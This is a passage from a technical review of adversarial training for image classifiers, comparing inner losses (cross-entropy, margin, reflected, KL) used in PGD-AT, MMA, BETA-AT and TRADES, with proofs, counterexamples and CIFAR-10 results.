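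PGD also stops short of the exact maximum, which can halt training entirely. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which mistaking the wrong point for the maximiser produces a zero gradient. A loss of $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between 0 and 1 behaves this way. At $\theta=1$ the worst case is $\delta=1$, where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1, but an attack that stops at $\delta=0$ gives a gradient of 0.

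Mądry and colleagues offered evidence that PGD comes close enough to the maximum loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, on networks with and without adversarial training. For each image, the final cross-entropy values clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that this doesn't rule out an isolated higher maximum that gradient methods rarely reach.

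The same experiment raises a different difficulty, however. The end points had similar losses but lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another. An image may therefore have many perturbations that are about equally bad, and the gradient at one of them may be a poor guide to the others. When several perturbations tie for the maximum, the rate of change of $g$ along a direction $v$ is

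$$g'(\theta_0;v)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta^*}\ \big\langle\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,\delta),\,v\big\rangle,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the set of all maximisers. A step lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss at every one of them.

Mądry and colleagues had written that, for continuously differentiable functions, gradients at inner maximisers give descent directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is wrong, since a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with loss gradients $(1,0)$ at one and $(-1,1)$ at the other. A step along $(-1,0)$, against the first gradient, lowers the loss at the first perturbation but raises it at the second, so the worst-case loss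 goes up, however small the step. Moving along the gradient does raise the maximum, but when perturbations tie, moving the opposite way may not lower it.

Averaging the two gradients, with weight 0.6 on $(1,0)$ and 0.4 on $(-1,1)$, gives $(0.2,0.4)$, and a step against this average lowers both losses equally. Latorre and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Danskin's descent direction. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method generates several adversarial examples for each input and searches for the best combination of their gradients.

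The correction has made little practical difference so far. Latorre and colleagues report that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and batch normalisation (which rescales activations within each batch), and that current theory cannot explain why. This may be because PGD starts from a new random point each time it attacks an image, so training averages over many of the near-tied maximisers across epochs, though that is a guess. The objection is also no reason to prefer another inner loss. Ties between maximisers are just as possible when the attack and the learner both use the margin, and if a margin attack is paired with a cross-entropy learner, the equality of gradients fails even when the maximiser is unique.

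### Distance to the decision boundary

Using cross-entropy in both places also has a geometric justification. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) study the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, which they call the margin. The term input-space margin distinguishes this distance between images from the margin loss, which is a difference between logits. Doubling every logit doubles the margin loss but leaves the input-space margin unchanged, because the decision boundary does not move. A correctly classified image is robust at a budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when its input-space margin, $d$, is greater than $\varepsilon$.

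To connect this distance with cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues replace the maximum in the margin loss with a smooth version, the soft logit margin:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}}=\log\sum_{i\ne y}e^{z_i}-z_y .$$

It is never below the margin loss and never more than $\log(K-1)$ above it. Cross-entropy is an increasing function of it,

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}=\log\big(1+e^{\ell_{\text{soft}}}\big),\qquad \nabla\ell_{\text{CE}}=(1-p_y)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{soft}},$$

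so a PGD attack produces the same perturbation with either loss. The same relation holds for gradients with respect to the weights, where the factor $1-p_y$ changes only the size of the step. This extends the two-class equivalence between cross-entropy and the margin to any number of classes, with the soft margin taking the place of the hard one.

Ding and colleagues then prove that lowering the margin loss at the shortest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the input-space margin. In one dimension, this is because the loss rises as the perturbation grows and crosses zero at the decision boundary, so lowering the loss there moves the boundary farther from the input.

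Ordinary adversarial training pushes the curve down at a fixed budget instead. Suppose that both players use the margin loss and that an update lowers its worst-case value within the budget, which was $\rho^*$ before the update. The shortest perturbation that reaches the old level $\rho^*$ then cannot become shorter. What this means for the boundary depends on the budget:

- If $\varepsilon=d$, the old level is zero, which is the boundary itself, and the input-space margin does not shrink.
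- If $\varepsilon<d$, the old level lies inside the boundary, and training raises a lower bound on the input-space margin.
- If $\varepsilon>d$, the old level lies beyond the boundary, and training raises only an upper bound.

Raising the lower bound does not force $d$ itself to grow, but the loss remains negative throughout the box after the update, so the image remains robust at $\varepsilon$. An upper bound gives no such assurance. For example, with a budget of 8/255 and a boundary at 3/255, an update could reduce the worst-case margin loss from 2 to 1.5 while the boundary moves closer, to 2/255.

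The corresponding lower-bound guarantee for cross-entropy is stricter, requiring the true-class probability to stay at or above one half throughout the box. The soft margin reaches zero where that probability is exactly one half, which can happen before the network makes an error. If the probability falls to 0.4 somewhere in the box but the network still classifies every point correctly, the image is robust but the guarantee does not cover it. The theorems thus support a shared loss more strongly than they support cross-entropy, because using margin loss in both places would have the wider guarantee. Ding and colleagues chose cross-entropy for practical reasons. They found that the margin loss has unstable gradients, which jump when the strongest rival class changes, and noted that it does not use all the information in the logits.

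The guarantee also leaves out many images at the usual budget. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the budget exceeded the input-space margin for more than half of the test images. The share will be different for training images, and it changes during training.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, proposed by Ding and colleagues, gives each correctly classified image its own perturbation budget. It runs PGD, searches along the resulting direction for the point where the soft margin crosses zero, and trains with cross-entropy at that point. This part of the loss excludes images whose estimated distance exceeds a set maximum. For misclassified images, MMA uses cross-entropy on the clean image. The final version also adds a clean cross-entropy term for correctly classified images, because without it the loss surface became so flat that it was hard for PGD to find the boundary.

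The predicted difference appeared in 500 CIFAR-10 training images, whose distances to the decision boundary were estimated with a 1,000-step attack after every epoch. Under fixed-budget training with a Euclidean budget of 2.5, 37.8 percent of the images ended within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4 percent under MMA training. Fixed-budget training left some images well over 2.5 from the boundary and others almost on it, as the upper-bound case allows.

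The theory also predicts that training should go better if the budget starts small, below most examples' distances to the decision boundary. Training with an L-infinity budget of 24/255 from the start failed, with 10.9 percent clean accuracy, close to chance for ten classes. When the budget grew linearly over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.36 percent. This result fits the theory but has another possible explanation, because Mądry and colleagues had seen small networks collapse to a constant answer under strong attacks and attributed this to limited capacity. At the usual budget of 8/255, the gradual increase made almost no difference to robust accuracy (46.19 percent against 46.47). MMA training reached 47.18 percent there, and its advantage over the fixed-budget network was clearer against perturbations larger than that network had trained on.

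### Consistency of worst-case losses

The argument so far assumes that lowering the worst-case cross-entropy is a good way to lower the robust error against a perfect attacker. Cross-entropy is used here as a surrogate, a loss that stands in for the error. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has an error rate that approaches its lowest possible value. Calibration is a related condition at a single input with a fixed label probability, and it is usually easier to check. In ordinary two-class classification, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, which cross-entropy does.

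Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, showed that the guarantee does not carry over to attacks. They studied two-class problems and the kind of loss used in adversarial training, which takes the highest value of a convex function over the allowed perturbations. These losses are not calibrated for several families of classifiers, including generalised linear models and one-layer neural networks. They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, even calibrated losses can fail to be consistent, and they confirmed such failures on simulated data. They concluded that commonly used surrogate losses come with no guarantee.

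Part of the difficulty comes from restricting the classifier to a particular family. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, removed that restriction and allowed any measurable function, which made a complete answer possible. Let $\phi(\alpha)$ be the loss when the classifier's score for the correct side is $\alpha$. The worst-case version of $\phi$ is consistent for all distributions if and only if

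$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)<\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest average loss when the label is a coin flip, and the right side is the loss at a score of zero. The condition therefore requires some nonzero score to have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets it. For example, two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, is 0.69 at zero and averages 0.81 over scores of 1 and −1. A ramp that falls from 1 at zero to 0 at some positive score, and is flat on either side, does meet it, because a large enough score in either direction gives an average loss of 0.5, compared with 1 at zero.

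Their counterexample shows that a classifier can have near-optimal worst-case cross-entropy and still get every example wrong under attack. Both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball, and the budget equals the ball's diameter, so the attacker can move any point to any other. The two labels are equally likely at every point, so a constant prediction achieves the best possible robust error of one half. Now take a classifier with a score of $1/n$ at the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can move every positive example off the centre and every negative one onto it, so the robust error is 100 percent. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{1/n})$, which approaches the optimum of 0.69 as $n$ grows, because a score with the wrong sign barely raises the loss when it is so close to zero.

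An earlier preprint, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022), claimed that ordinary consistency carries over to the adversarial setting whenever the data have a probability density. The counterexample contradicts this because it uses a uniform distribution on a ball, which has a density.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, replies that such distributions are atypical. For data with a density, a convex loss such as cross-entropy is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is essentially unique. Essentially unique means that wherever two optimal classifiers disagree, the disputed points can be assigned to either class in any way without raising the robust error. The ball example violates this condition because answering "positive" everywhere and "negative" everywhere are both optimal,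 but mixtures of the two are much worse. An equivalent condition is that, under some optimal attack, perturbed inputs for which both classes are equally likely have probability zero.

Frank's new results show how fast the robust error falls as the worst-case loss approaches its minimum. In the easiest case, some classifier has no robust error, such as when examples of different classes are always more than twice the budget apart. A model's robust error is then at most its worst-case cross-entropy divided by $\log 2$, the same bound that gave 29 percent above.

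When labels are noisy, the bound depends on how ambiguous they remain after an optimal attack. If the probability of either class always differs from one half by at least $\alpha$, then

$$\text{excess robust error}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\frac12-\alpha)}\times\text{excess worst-case loss},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value and $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss when one class has probability $\eta$. Frank's example has two separated intervals on a line, in which the positive class has probability 1/4 and 3/4 respectively, and a budget too small to close the gap. Here $\alpha$ is 1/4, and for cross-entropy the multiplier works out at about 20. To be sure of a robust error within one percentage point of the best, the worst-case cross-entropy would have to be within 0.0005 of its minimum. Frank notes that the constant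 may not be the best possible.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the multiplier goes to infinity and a more general bound is needed. This bound holds whenever the best robust classifier is essentially unique. Frank computes it for two overlapping Gaussians with equal variance, where the optimal attack shifts each Gaussian towards the other by the full budget. The bound holds while the budget is less than half the distance between the means, and weakens as the budget approaches that limit. At the limit, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, and consistency fails.

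These results refute the claim that minimising worst-case cross-entropy is generally unsound, but they apply to idealised training, with exact attacks, a classifier that can take any form, and only two classes. Labels that are unambiguous in the original data can also become ambiguous after an optimal attack, and Frank leaves open which properties of the data would prevent this.

The restriction to two classes matters most for the choice of inner loss, because with two classes the margin and cross-entropy have the same maximisers. With a cross-entropy learner, a margin attack therefore gives the same worst-case loss as a cross-entropy attack and fails on the ball example in the same way. This means the consistency objection applies to a convex outer loss. The inner losses can lead to different objectives only with three or more classes, which these theorems do not cover.

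## The case for a margin attack against a cross-entropy learner

With three or more classes, a margin attack and a cross-entropy attack can search for different perturbations. Robey and colleagues use this difference to argue for separate inner and outer losses.

### From one game to two losses

They start from the game that adversarial training would ideally solve, in which the attacker maximises the classification error and the learner minimises it. Gradient methods cannot use the error itself, so each player needs a substitute. The argument has four steps:

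1. The learner should minimise a smooth upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy.
2. An attacker who raises an upper bound may cause no error, even at the bound's exact maximum.
3. The attacker has a better substitute. Maximising the largest lead of any wrong class over the true class is equivalent to maximising the error.
4. The attacker should therefore maximise the margin while the learner minimises cross-entropy.

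In symbols, with $z_j(x+\delta)$ for the logits on the perturbed image, the non-zero-sum training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \max_{j\ne y}\ \big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big).$$

Step 3 is their Proposition 1, and its proof is short. If some allowed perturbation puts a wrong class ahead of the true class, the largest lead in the box is positive, so the perturbation that attains it also causes an error. If none does, no adversarial example exists, and every perturbation is equally good for an attacker who cares only about errors. The exception is a largest lead of exactly zero, where the true class ties with a wrong class and the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties.

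The proposition holds for any classifier, but only for the exact maximum of the margin. PGD finds approximate maxima, so a margin attack that uses it can miss errors too. Robey and colleagues say that the attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error, but the margin is not a lower bound, because it can be 5 when the error is 1. The proposition works because the margin is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

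They take step 2 further and claim that training against a cross-entropy attack "voids all guarantees" on robustness. That is too strong, because cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ wherever the network errs. Write $\delta_M$ for the perturbation with the highest margin. With exact attacks,

$$\text{robust error}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta_M)}{\log 2}\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\delta}\ell_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta)}{\log 2}.$$

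The middle term comes from the non-zero-sum objective and the right-hand term from PGD-AT's, so both objectives bound the robust error. The margin attack gives the tighter bound. The learner benefits because it no longer works to reduce the loss at harmless points, such as one with logits (0.1, 0, 0).

### Two examples of a missed error

In the many-class example, an attack can reach two outputs, and the first class is the true one. For a small number $t$, the network's probabilities are

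$$A=\big(\tfrac1K+t,\ \tfrac1K-t,\ \tfrac1K,\dots,\tfrac1K\big),\qquad B=\big(\tfrac12-t,\ \tfrac12+t,\ 0,\dots,0\big).$$

The network is right at $A$ and wrong at $B$. Cross-entropy is $-\log(\frac1K+t)$ at $A$ and $-\log(\frac12-t)$ at $B$, so an attack that maximizes it picks the harmless point $A$ whenever $t<\frac14-\frac1{2K}$. The threshold is 1/12 for three classes and 0.2 for ten. With two classes, no positive $t$ satisfies the condition.

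Robey and colleagues conclude more broadly from this example that cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large while the attack causes no error. The loss at $A$ grows without limit only as the number of classes does. For a fixed $K$, any loss above $\log K$ means an error, so a cross-entropy attack on CIFAR-10 can miss an error only on images where its maximum loss stays below $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. It will not miss errors on images it can push far past the decision boundary.

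The example lists two outputs without giving a classifier that produces them. Their other example supplies a classifier, which is linear and has two inputs and three classes:

$$z_1=-x_2,\qquad z_2=-x_1,\qquad z_3=x_1.$$

The image is the point $(0,-1)$, which has logits (1, 0, 0) and belongs to the first class. The attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Both maxima have exact solutions:

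| Inner loss | Best perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | right |
| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attack uses its whole budget to lower the true class's score, which leaves the two wrong classes tied just below it. Moving sideways would raise one wrong class's score and lower the other's by the same amount, which adds little to the sum of their exponentials. The margin attack ignores the class whose score falls and splits its budget between lowering the true class's score and raising one rival's. The cross-entropy attack fails in the same way at every budget between about 0.71, the shortest distance to an error, and 1, the distance at which the straight path also reaches an error.

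This particular example depends on the Euclidean ball. In an L-infinity box, the attacker can use the full budget on both inputs at once, and cross-entropy is then highest at a corner that also maximises the margin. Another linear classifier restores the disagreement inside a box. Let two pixels change by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each between −1 and 1, and let the leads of the two wrong classes be

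$$-1+\delta_1-0.1\,\delta_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -1-0.1\,\delta_1+\delta_2.$$

At the corner (1, 1), both wrong classes have logits 0.1 below the true class's, so the network is right, and cross-entropy is 1.03. At (1, −1), one wrong class is 0.1 above the true class and the other is 2.1 below, so the network is wrong, but cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that exactly maximizes cross-entropy therefore chooses (1, 1) and misses the error at (1, −1). This example proves that such misses are possible, but only experiments can show how often they happen with trained networks.

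### One attack for each wrong class

The margin is awkward for gradient methods because it takes a maximum over rival classes, so the only rival that affects its gradient at any point is the strongest one there. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, give an example where this fails. The logits are $z_1=2x_1$, $z_2=x_1$ and $z_3=10x_2$, the image is $(1,0)$ with the first class true, and the Euclidean budget is 0.3. The starting logits are (2, 1, 0), so the strongest rival is the second class. It can never overtake the first within the budget, because its logit is always half as large. But moving $x_2$ up by 0.3 raises the third logit to 3, above the first class's 2.

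A margin attack that starts from the clean image targets only the second class, so it pushes $x_1$ down and fails. Cross-entropy succeeds in a single step of length 0.3. Its gradient gives the third class only 9 percent of the probability weight, but that class's logit is so sensitive to $x_2$ that the gradient points mostly towards the third class. A random start can also make the margin attack succeed, because in about three starts out of ten the third class is already the strongest rival.

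Robey and colleagues avoid the problem with the Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which runs one attack towards each wrong class:

1. For each of the $K-1$ wrong classes, draw a random starting perturbation in the box.
2. At each step, move the perturbation for class $j$ up the gradient of $z_j-z_y$, then project it back into the box and the valid pixel range.
3. After the last step, compute the lead that each perturbation gives its own target class, and return the perturbation with the largest lead.

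Each attack performs gradient ascent on a smooth function and can use a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, which rescales its steps according to recent gradients. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) draws an image, runs BETA on the model with its current weights, and updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy between the model's output on the perturbed image and the true label.

BETA-AT needs more computation than PGD-AT. On CIFAR-10, its nine ten-step attacks and one weight update take 91 gradient computations, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD-AT. BETA-AT needs 46 with five steps and 181 with twenty. The number of computations also grows with the number of classes, so ten-step BETA-AT on a 100-class problem would need 991.

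Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the paper's experiments and adds a paragraph on this extra computation. The method computes a perturbation for every class but trains on only one, and Robey accepts that this may count as wasted effort. He presents the extra computation as a tradeoff for reducing robust overfitting and measuring robustness without hand-tuned heuristics. He leaves to future work whether BETA converges and how much data BETA-AT needs.

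The paper's appendix describes a variant that uses all the perturbations. The learner minimises a weighted average of the cross-entropies at the $K-1$ perturbed images, with weights

$$\lambda_j=\frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{i\neq y}e^{\mu M_i}},$$

where $M_j$ is the lead that the attack on class $j$ achieved and $\mu$ sets how strongly the average favours the largest lead. If two classes give equal leads, both perturbations count equally. The results table has no entry for this variant.

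Robey and colleagues justify the weights by smoothing the maximum over classes into $\frac1\mu\log\sum_j e^{\mu M_j}$. This is an upper bound on the largest lead, not a lower bound as they state, and exceeds it by at most $\log(K-1)/\mu$. With $\mu=1$ and a single perturbation for all classes, it is exactly the soft logit margin of Ding and colleagues, which has the same maximiser as cross-entropy. Little therefore separates the two attacks, since the most natural way to smooth the margin leads to the same maximiser as cross-entropy. The variant still differs from a cross-entropy attack because each class keeps its own perturbation.

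### BETA as a test-time attack

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine strong CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran BETA for 30 steps with RMSprop. Its estimates of robust accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, and it was about five times as fast on average. For the top model, the estimates were 70.78 percent with BETA and 70.69 percent with AutoAttack.

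These results support step 3 of the argument, since an attack that uses an ordinary optimiser to increase each wrong class's lead over the correct class finds nearly every error that a much longer ensemble finds. They do not show that BETA is better than existing targeted attacks. AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack, which also runs once for each chosen wrong class, used the same number of steps, and its estimate equalled BETA's on one model and was slightly lower on the other eight. The comparison also does not test BETA-AT, because other researchers had trained all nine models.

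### BETA-AT on CIFAR-10

The training experiments used a ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, and the usual budget of 8/255. The competing methods used ten-step attacks in training. Robey and colleagues tested two checkpoints of each network, the best on held-out images and the last from training. Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent at the best and then the last checkpoint. The three attack columns are a 40-step PGD attack, a ten-step BETA attack and APGD.

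| Training method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
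| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

With the same number of steps, BETA-AT and PGD-AT have nearly the same accuracy under APGD at their best checkpoints, 44.32 and 44.36 percent, but BETA-AT's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. At the last checkpoint, BETA-AT leads under APGD by 1.5 points, 44.12 to 42.62 percent, because PGD-AT's accuracy fell late in training while BETA-AT's hardly did.

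Adding steps to BETA-AT raises robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With 5, 10 and 20 steps, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint is 87.02, 85.37 and 82.11 percent, and accuracy under APGD is 41.44, 44.32 and 45.27 percent. Under APGD, the 20-step version is 0.9 points more accurate than PGD-AT at the best checkpoint and 2.6 points more accurate at the last. Its clean accuracy at the best checkpoint is 1.6 points lower, and it needs more than sixteen times as many gradient computations. The table has no version of PGD-AT with a similar number of gradient computations. An appendix figure plots PGD-AT and TRADES with 5, 10 and 20 steps against training time, but it measures robustness only with a 20-step PGD attack.

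The last PGD-AT checkpoint scores 42.62 percent under APGD but 39.45 under plain PGD, although Croce and Hein designed APGD to be the stronger attack. The last MART checkpoint shows the same reversal, 42.90 against 41.55. The strongest attack on each network gives the most accurate estimate of its robustness. By each network's lowest score in the table, ten-step BETA-AT leads PGD-AT by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint (44.32 to 43.64) and by 4.7 at the last (44.12 to 39.45). The APGD scores therefore understate BETA-AT's lead at the last checkpoint. The reversals also suggest that the APGD runs were weaker than they should have been, in which case the BETA-AT figures may be too high as well.

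All six BETA-AT checkpoints in the table also look more robust under the ten-step BETA attack than under APGD, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. For PGD-AT and MART, BETA is the stronger attack at both checkpoints. This pattern would appear if the BETA-AT networks had adapted to the attack they trained on, and Gowal and colleagues saw signs of gradient masking in networks trained on margin attacks. Full AutoAttack would help to detect masking, but Robey and colleagues ran it only on the nine leaderboard models, not on networks trained with BETA-AT. They also report a single number for each cell and mention no repeated runs, so a gap of half a point or less may be noise.

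### Whether robust overfitting disappears

Robey and colleagues say that their formulation eliminates robust overfitting, which they blame on the use of an improper inner loss. The observation holds up fairly well, though "greatly reduces" would be more accurate than "eliminates". Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD-AT lost 6.5 points under 40-step PGD, 3.4 under BETA and 1.7 under APGD, while 10-step BETA-AT lost about 0.2 under each. The other versions of BETA-AT were less stable. The 20-step network lost 1.0 point under BETA, and the 5-step network lost 1.4 under 40-step PGD.

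The explanation is much weaker than the observation, because moving from PGD-AT to BETA-AT changes several things at once. The inner loss changes from cross-entropy to the margin. The attack also starts from nine random points, pursues nine separate targets, keeps the worst result, and uses about nine times as much computation. Any of these could make the training images harder to memorise. Separating them would take a few further runs:

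- PGD-AT with nine random restarts, keeping the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy.
- Targeted cross-entropy attacks on each wrong class, keeping the perturbation with the largest lead.
- A single untargeted margin attack at PGD-AT's usual cost.

If the first two also prevented robust overfitting, the extra search would be the likely cause. If the untargeted margin attack alone prevented it, the loss would be the likely cause.

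The proposed cause is also a poor explanation of robust overfitting, which is a gap in robustness between training and test images. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument concern whether an attack finds an error on a given image, and they apply equally to both sets. They give no reason to expect robustness on new images to rise and then fall as training continues.

Two-class problems offer a sharper test, because cross-entropy and the margin have the same maximisers there. If the mismatch between the attacker's loss and the error caused robust overfitting, PGD-AT on two CIFAR-10 classes should not suffer from it, provided the attacks come close to the maximum. If it still shows robust overfitting, something else is at least partly responsible. Robey and colleagues ran all their training experiments with ten classes.

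### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora arrive at different losses for the two players by another route, starting from a two-class problem with labels $y=\pm1$ and a single score $f(x)$. Let $s=y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is correct. The learner's cross-entropy is $\ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$, an upper bound on the error up to a constant factor. For the attacker they reflect this curve about the origin:

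$$\ell_-(s)=-\ell(-s)=-\log(1+e^{s}).$$

The reflected loss is the logarithm of the wrong class's probability, so it is always negative and lies below the error everywhere. An attacker who uses it therefore tries to make the wrong class likely, whereas a cross-entropy attacker tries to make the right class unlikely.

With two classes these goals coincide. Both losses rise whenever $s$ falls, so they have the same maximisers and their gradients differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, and the reflected gradient to the probability of the right class. When the network classifies an image confidently and correctly, the cross-entropy gradient is therefore at its weakest and the reflected gradient at its strongest.

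The reflected loss is also concave in the score, which lets Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD makes progress. Their network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a constant $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. Suppose that some perturbation $\delta^*$ within the Euclidean budget $\nu$ fools the network by a sufficient margin. For a small enough step size $\eta$, $T$ steps of PGD on the reflected loss then find a perturbation $\hat\delta$ with

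$$p_{\text{wrong}}(\delta^*)\ \le\ 2\,p_{\text{wrong}}(\hat\delta)+\frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}.$$

The last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, but the factor of two remains. If the best attack gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that PGD reaches 0.45, which is not enough to change the prediction.

It is still enough to prove a result about training. If a straight boundary separates the two classes by a distance $\gamma$ greater than the budget $\nu$, adversarial training with the reflected attack reaches any small target rate of confident errors under attack. The number of training steps grows as $1/(\gamma-\nu)^2$, and the result holds for hidden layers of any width. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would suffice for such data, but they know of no earlier guarantee for neural networks even in this simple setting.

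Their experiments fit the view that reflection matters only because it changes the size of the gradient. They trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and averaged over ten runs. On a network without adversarial training, a Euclidean PGD attack with cross-entropy caused errors on 0.3 percent of test images, while the same attack with the reflected loss caused errors on 25.6 percent. For the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, which discard the gradient's size, the two losses gave the same results to three decimal places.

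Their L-infinity PGD attack on this network also behaved as if it used the raw gradient. It produced an error rate of 3.3 percent with cross-entropy, far below the one-step sign attack's 23.6 percent. Switching to the reflected loss raised the rate to 28.6 percent, the same as the iterated sign attack's.

Reflection helped training in the same cases. Under the reflected Euclidean attack, the network trained on ordinary Euclidean PGD had an error rate of 3.4 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for the network trained on the reflected version. For L-infinity training, the difference in error rate under the L-infinity attacks was 0.1 percentage points.

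With more than two classes, the attack must choose which wrong class to make likely. Mianjy and Arora choose the one with the highest probability and note that this greedy rule can fail, as it does in their three-class example above. Even with a well-chosen target, maximising its probability may not cause an error. Suppose that the first class is true and the attack can reach probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) or (0.30, 0.36, 0.34). An attack that maximises the second class's probability picks the first output, which the network still classifies correctly, and misses the error at the second. The reflected loss is a lower bound on the error in both cases, so an attack that maximises a lower bound can still miss errors. The margin avoids this failure because it compares the wrong class directly with the true class.

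Mianjy and Arora found a three-class problem where the reflected loss is better than cross-entropy at identifying perturbations that change the answer. The logits equal the input, which is (3, 2, 1), and the first class is correct. The Euclidean budget is 0.7078, barely more than the 0.7071 needed to change the answer. They searched a grid of 800 points along each dimension and ranked the perturbations by each loss. The top-ranked perturbations changed the answer much more often with the reflected loss than with cross-entropy, because the perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy uses part of the budget to raise the third logit.

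On CIFAR-10 this advantage disappeared. They trained a residual network for 20 epochs with and without reflection, at four training budgets and four numbers of attack steps, and tested every network with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Robust accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points within each of the sixteen pairs. With a budget of 8/255 and 16 steps, robust accuracy was 48.92 percent for cross-entropy and 48.79 percent for the reflected loss, and clean accuracy was 78.40 and 78.38 percent.

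This comparison changes the attacker's loss but, unlike the step from PGD-AT to BETA-AT, keeps the number of attacks and the compute they need almost the same. Its null result makes it less likely that BETA-AT benefited from replacing an upper bound with a lower bound. The comparison is not decisive, because the greedy reflected loss is not the margin, and 20 epochs may be too short for robust overfitting to appear. Mianjy and Arora remark that much weaker attacks still produced competitive networks in their two-class experiments, which suggests that adversarial training does not need the strongest attack to succeed.

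## The case for a KL-divergence attack

A KL attack searches for the perturbation that changes the network's prediction most, whether or not the answer becomes wrong. It comes from TRADES, a training method whose derivation starts with the robust error and ends with the attack.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start with two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the network's answer. An attacker can get a wrong answer in two situations. Either the network already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the image correctly but the decision boundary lies within the budget. The shares of images in these two situations are the natural error and the boundary error, so

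$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Natural error and boundary error, the two parts of robust error, can conflict. In their toy example, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between stripes as wide as the perturbation budget. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attack can move every input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100 percent. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50 percent and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50 percent.

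Both errors are step functions, so training needs a smooth upper bound on each. For the natural error, an ordinary loss $\phi$ on the clean image will do. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that an image is within reach of the boundary exactly when some allowed $x'$ gives $f(x)f(x')\le 0$. If $\phi$ decreases and is at least 1 at zero, then

$$\mathcal R_{\text{bdy}}\ \le\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'}\ \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

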